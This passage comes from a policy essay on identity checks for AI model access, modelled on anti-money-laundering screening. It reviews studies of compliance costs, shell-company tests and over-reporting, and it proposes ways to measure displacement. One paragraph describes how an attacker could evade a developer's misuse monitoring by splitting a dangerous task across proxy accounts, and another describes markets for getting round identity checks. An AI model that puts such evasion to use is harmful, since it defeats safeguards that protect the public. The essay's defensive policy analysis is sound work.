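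Banks have stronger legal protection. A customer generally can't sue an American bank for filing a suspicious activity report, and the bank may not tell the customer about it. But that safe harbour covers reports to the government, so copying it would mainly help a developer that wanted to alert the FBI. Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act is a better model for warnings between companies. It protects banks that tell each other about suspected money laundering, provided they have notified the Treasury that they intend to share information and they keep it secure.

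A safe harbour for AI companies would probably speed up warnings but also remove a reason to be careful. As the earlier example showed, most people who fail a check are honest. The protection should therefore cover specific evidence of misuse, such as a prompt template that appears in hundreds of accounts, but not a failed identity check alone. Recipients should have to look at their own evidence before they refuse anyone, and warnings should expire. The FCC's proposal would usefully limit protection to phone companies whose decision to refuse service was "objectively reasonable".

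Even with a well-drafted safe harbour, a routing service would have little reason to volunteer a warning about one of its largest customers, so it would also need a duty to answer when a cloud provider or developer asks about a particular code.

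## What screening costs and whether it works

Banks have had to check their customers for decades, so finance has the longest record of what such duties cost and achieve. Their cost is easier to establish than their effect, partly because officials disagree about what the duties are for. In *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, Ferwerda (2018) reports that policymakers and prosecutors across the EU named different goals. Some wanted to reduce money laundering, while others wanted to confiscate criminals' assets, fight tax evasion or comply with the FATF's recommendations. A country could comply with those recommendations and still do badly on all the other goals.

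### What banks spend and what they catch

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), the best-known estimate, calculated that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. According to the underlying figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, while banks and other businesses spend over $300 billion on compliance.

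Pol calls the data "poorly validated" and concedes that the findings "cannot be definitive". The weakest number is the total amount laundered. According to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026), the United Nations puts it between $800 billion and $2 trillion a year, and researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Pol, in *Ron Pol details his research*, also cites higher estimates of the share intercepted, 0.2 percent from the UN and 1.1 percent from Europol, but even Europol's figure leaves criminals with nearly 99 percent.

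A more serious objection is that Pol measures the wrong benefit. Customer checks are supposed to prevent crime, and the amount of money police seize afterwards is a poor measure of how much they prevented. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) argues that the checks also make crime more expensive. Its evidence comes from six Dutch operations that smuggled drug money to Colombia as cash. They typically sent €300,000 per package, at a total cost of 10 to 15 percent, or €30,000 to €45,000. A bank transfer would have cost about 0.5 percent, or €1,500.

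The Dutch cases show that some traffickers paid heavily to avoid banks, with most of the extra cost going to other criminals. They don't show how many other traffickers used a bank. *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2025) summarises a research review by Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter, which found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. This is compatible with the Dutch figures, because the first rules may have raised the price of laundering and thirty years of further rules may have added little.

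Nazzari and Reuter did find one clear benefit. Banks' reports help investigators build cases against drug traffickers, people smugglers and other criminals who launder large sums. FinCEN's reports on house sales were useful for much the same reason. So a check that doesn't deter people can still help investigators catch them, as long as somebody keeps the records.

### Asking for a shell company

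Most evidence about customer checks comes from the firms that carry them out or the agencies that supervise them. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested the checks directly. In about 2010 and 2011 they posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. These firms set up companies for clients, and international rules require them to be able to identify a company's real owner. Each consultant asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed.

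Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for none at all.

The researchers assigned the emails at random, so they could test whether firms were warier of riskier customers. The low-risk consultants came from countries such as Norway and New Zealand. The "corruption" consultants came from countries such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. The "terrorism" consultants were citizens of countries such as Yemen, lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim charities. These were the results outside the separate American sample:

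| Customer | Emails | No reply | Offer with no identification | Firms to approach, on average, for such an offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 45% | 8.7% | 11.5 |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 54% | 8.9% | 11.3 |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58% | 5.4% | 18.5 |

A customer who looked like a corrupt official could get an anonymous company as easily as a Norwegian consultant could. The terrorism profile made it harder, but sending 18 or 19 emails is not much of an obstacle. At the overall rate of 8.4 percent, someone who wrote to 30 firms would have about a 93 percent chance of being offered at least one anonymous company. API resellers present the same problem, because a customer needs to find only one careless seller.

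Most of the firms that never replied were probably not avoiding a suspicious customer. When the researchers sent them a harmless email asking whether they were still in business, more than 90 percent ignored that too. A stronger objection is that the researchers did not buy any companies, so a firm that asked for nothing in its emails might still have wanted a passport before completing the sale.

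Identification duties did not fail everywhere in the experiment. Firms in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never offered an anonymous company, and tax havens as a group did three times better than rich countries. Allred, Findley and colleagues also found in *Anonymous shell companies* that firms in rich countries complied less. In the American sample, 41.5 percent of the firms that replied asked for no documents. The United States did not license or regulate these firms, whereas several countries that did had near-perfect records. Telling American firms about the international standard made little difference, but mentioning that the tax authority enforced disclosure cut the share of anonymous offers from 11.1 to 7.6 percent. For a legal duty on AI resellers to work, a regulator would probably have to inspect them.

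The team repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of stricter rules. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reported that a customer now had to approach about 10 firms to get an anonymous company, compared with 11 before. The two rounds used different lists of firms, so the difference doesn't prove that screening got worse, but it is hard to call it an improvement. Many countries had spent the decade building public registers of company owners. One owner gave his name as Jesus Christ and his country of residence as "Heaven" on Britain's register, which didn't verify entries.

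Banks face much heavier regulation than company-formation agents, but the researchers' follow-up study found that they did not ask riskier customers for more proof. The researchers set up real companies in places with different risks, including Australia, the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Pakistan, and asked banks for accounts. They sent 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks and got replies to 22.7 percent of the emails, according to a draft by Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) in *Behavioral Institutionalism*. Banks refused more often when the company came from Pakistan or insisted on secrecy. The companies' turnover, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million, made no significant difference to how banks treated them.

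The published version, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), concluded that banks only marginally distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, if at all. It suggests that large organisations follow fixed routines for new customers rather than assessing each one. The emails tested only the first contact, and a bank could check more closely before it opened the account. Still, a law that required AI companies to "take a risk-based approach" might lead them to use one standard form for every customer. A specific trigger, such as a request for help with a listed organism, would be easier to build into a routine.

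### Too many reports

Heavy fines meant to make companies take their duties seriously can backfire when those duties include reporting, as Takáts (2006) showed in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*. A bank risks a fine for failing to report a transfer that turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an honest customer. If the fine is large enough, the bank protects itself by reporting almost everything.

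An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Of 10,000 transfers, 100 are laundering, and the bank's monitoring correctly classifies 90 percent of both the laundering and the honest transfers. It flags 90 of the laundering transfers and 990 honest ones. If the bank reports all 1,080, one report in 12 identifies actual laundering, compared with one in 100 if investigators chose transfers at random.

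The other 8,920 transfers include ten that are laundering. The bank will report these transfers as well if

β · I · F > c

where β is the chance that an unflagged transfer is laundering (10 in 8,920), I is the chance that investigators discover it anyway, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing a report. Suppose I is 10 percent and c is $50. With a fine of $100,000, leaving an unflagged transfer unreported costs the bank about $11 on average, so it files nothing. With a fine of $1 million, it costs about $112, and the bank does best to report all 10,000. Investigators then learn no more than if it had reported none.

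American data loosely fit this account. Banks' suspicious activity reports rose by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while prosecutions for laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell. Prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, especially after the September 2001 attacks. FinCEN also didn't start fining banks for failing to file reports until 2002, although other laundering penalties had already risen sharply.

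Evidence from Europe is mixed. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reports increased in most countries while the quality of the information fell, but that the Netherlands avoided this. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used detailed Italian data on inspections and report quality, and found that inspections led banks to file more reports, including good ones. Pressure can apparently improve reporting if inspectors look at how a bank works and don't just punish its omissions.

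Takáts's remedies are smaller fines, a fee for each report and a period without fines for banks that report well. In April 2026 FinCEN made a proposal that goes partly in this direction. According to The Regulatory Review, it would give banks more freedom to decide where the risks lie and reserve enforcement for serious or systemic failures. The bank experiment is a reason for caution, since banks made little use of the discretion they already had. The TD Bank case is another. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and faced more than $3 billion in penalties after failing to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions over ten years, while its compliance programme looked adequate on paper.

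An AI company would have the same incentive as a bank to over-report if the law fined it only for the attackers it missed. It could also generate reports much faster, because its classifiers already flag requests automatically.

### Who pays for the checks

Much of the harm from screening falls on honest customers whom a company finds too expensive to check. The Regulatory Review summarises work by George Pavlidis on banks that end relationships with higher-risk clients and put heavy demands on non-profits. Whole countries can be affected, as when South Sudan had trouble getting international finance because it could not comply with the FATF's recommendations, according to Nazzari and Reuter. An AI company could similarly drop a customer who pays $20 a month and has identity papers from a country that its verification contractor doesn't know well, because a manual review might cost more than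 the customer will ever bring in.

Someone without suitable identity documents can't pass even a lenient check. A refugee with an expired passport may be who they say they are but have no way to prove it. If identity checks apply only to restricted capabilities, this person can still use an ordinary model, but a check at sign-up would exclude them completely.

Other people have valid identity documents but good reasons not to show them. A journalist who asks a model to analyse leaked documents, or a dissident who asks how to avoid surveillance, may be in danger if the company links those questions to a name. Unlike a bank's payment records, a record of prompts can show what a customer was thinking of doing. Judge and Kashyap (2024) warn that anti-money-laundering rules affect civil liberties in ways that often aren't apparent, and that there has been very little public debate about them.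 The problem is milder for security researchers, who may not want a model developer to know which company's software they are testing.

Businesses worry about confidentiality too. When the US proposed identity checks for cloud customers in 2024, French AI experts warned President Macron that the scheme raised concerns about privacy and trade secrets. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) adds that customers would have to disclose sensitive details, such as their history of security breaches, that cloud companies probably couldn't verify.

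Screening costs small sellers more per customer, as the example of the reseller with a compliance officer showed. The Global Anticorruption Blog raises the possibility that large banks tolerate expensive rules because the rules keep competitors out. It offers no direct evidence, but it cites a review which found that fines for breaking these rules, if anything, raise banks' share prices.

Screening may harm people who never use the model and are least able to bear the harm. Qian reports that agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people who will complete identity checks for somebody else's account. This comes from informal conversations and desk research, so the scale is unclear. A documented precedent involves Worldcoin, a project that verifies people by scanning their irises. Black-market dealers sold scans from Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30. A dealer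 who has somebody's face and documents can reuse them for a fraudulent loan or a deepfake, and the person who sold them may be held responsible.

### The case that access checks fail

Qian concludes from the Chinese market that each new check creates a business in getting round it. Developers' sign-up rules created the trade in foreign phone numbers and payment accounts, and identity checks that require a live selfie have added deepfake tools and recruiters.

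She also describes how an attacker could use this market to defeat monitoring by splitting a dangerous task into harmless-looking steps and sending them through several proxy accounts. A developer can find thousands of accounts that repeat the same spam, but it would struggle to connect five seemingly unrelated questions from five accounts.

Uren is almost as pessimistic. He thinks the abandoned export controls on Fable probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they stopped everyone from using the model. He has more hope for penalties on particular companies, such as Alibaba, which has something to lose because it has investors and operations in the United States. But he notes that in June 2026 the administration reportedly held back from blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid a dispute with Beijing.

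Defenders of access checks could reply, as Moneyness does for banks, that getting round them is expensive. This could be true of AI even though Chinese customers pay transfer stations much less than the official price. The discount comes from other sources, such as shared subscriptions, free credit and perhaps the sale of customers' logs, and the stations could presumably charge even less if there were no identity checks.

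To estimate roughly how much an identity check adds to the cost of misuse, suppose each verified account costs a seller $30, the highest price paid for the Worldcoin scans. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba used about 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges, so the identities would have cost about $750,000, or 2.6 cents per exchange, which a large company could easily afford. But those accounts lasted for an average of more than 1,100 exchanges each. If Anthropic had closed each one after 100, the same campaign would have needed 288,000 identities and cost $8.6 million, and the recruiters would have had to find all those people. An identity check is therefore much more useful to a company that also detects misuse quickly.

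Customers of a transfer station also take risks. The operator can read everything they send, and some Chinese developers warn of blackmail. A programmer may not mind much, but someone planning an attack would be revealing the plan to a stranger who has a financial reason to keep a copy.

Delaying barred users also has some value, particularly against cyberattacks. If a barred attacker needs two weeks to find a working account, defenders have two more weeks to repair the flaw the attacker plans to exploit. Barred users may also leave traces even when they get through, such as the request metadata Anthropic used to identify particular researchers.

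The sceptics are probably right about laboratories and organised sellers. But a study of a commercial market provides little evidence about lone amateurs, who may not know how to use that market or may give up after the first refusal.

### What nobody has measured

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, found that American agencies fighting illicit finance have no shared overall goal and don't collect or assess information on performance, according to The Regulatory Review. As a result, they can't say how well they are doing. An AI law could avoid this problem by requiring companies to collect the figures needed to measure performance from the start. The number of customers refused would be a poor measure of success, since a company can raise it by refusing honest people.

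The most important missing number is displacement, meaning how much misuse screening moves elsewhere instead of preventing. A developer that already asks only some users for identification could measure part of it with an experiment. It would take, say, 20,000 accounts with weak signs of misuse and ask a random half for identity documents. It would then count confirmed misuse in both groups, and look for people who abandoned the check and came back with the same payment card, device or prompt template. Accounts with strong signs of danger would be excluded, because nobody should leave those unchecked for the sake of research.

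Measuring misuse at one company would still miss anyone who moved to another. If misuse fell by half among the checked accounts, some of the users who left might be asking a rival's model the same questions. To find out, several developers would have to compare anonymous codes for the people who left.

Researchers could test resellers the way Findley and colleagues tested company-formation agents. They would approach every reseller they could find with several customer profiles, such as a local student, a new consulting firm and a firm with a parent company in a barred country, and record what each reseller asked for. They could then calculate how many resellers a barred buyer has to try, on average, before one grants it access. Most resellers probably open accounts automatically, so emailing them wouldn't be enough. The testers would also have to sign up and send harmless prompts, and they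 would need developers' permission to do this without breaking the terms of service. They should also use real companies, as the bank study did, partly because false statements to a seller may be illegal.

Researchers could collect black-market prices more cheaply. If an account merchant sells both verified and unverified Claude accounts, the price difference is a direct estimate of what the identity check costs an evader. Researchers could record it daily to see whether it rises when Anthropic tightens the check, and how soon it falls again.

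Wrongful refusals need a separate test, because many honest people who fail a check won't appeal. A developer could recruit several thousand volunteers whose identities it has already confirmed in person, including people with foreign, damaged or unusual documents, and put them through the normal process. With 5,000 volunteers, a wrongful refusal rate of 0.5 percent would produce about 25 refusals. That would be enough to estimate the overall rate roughly but not to compare countries, so the developer would need larger samples from the places where it expects the most wrongful refusals.
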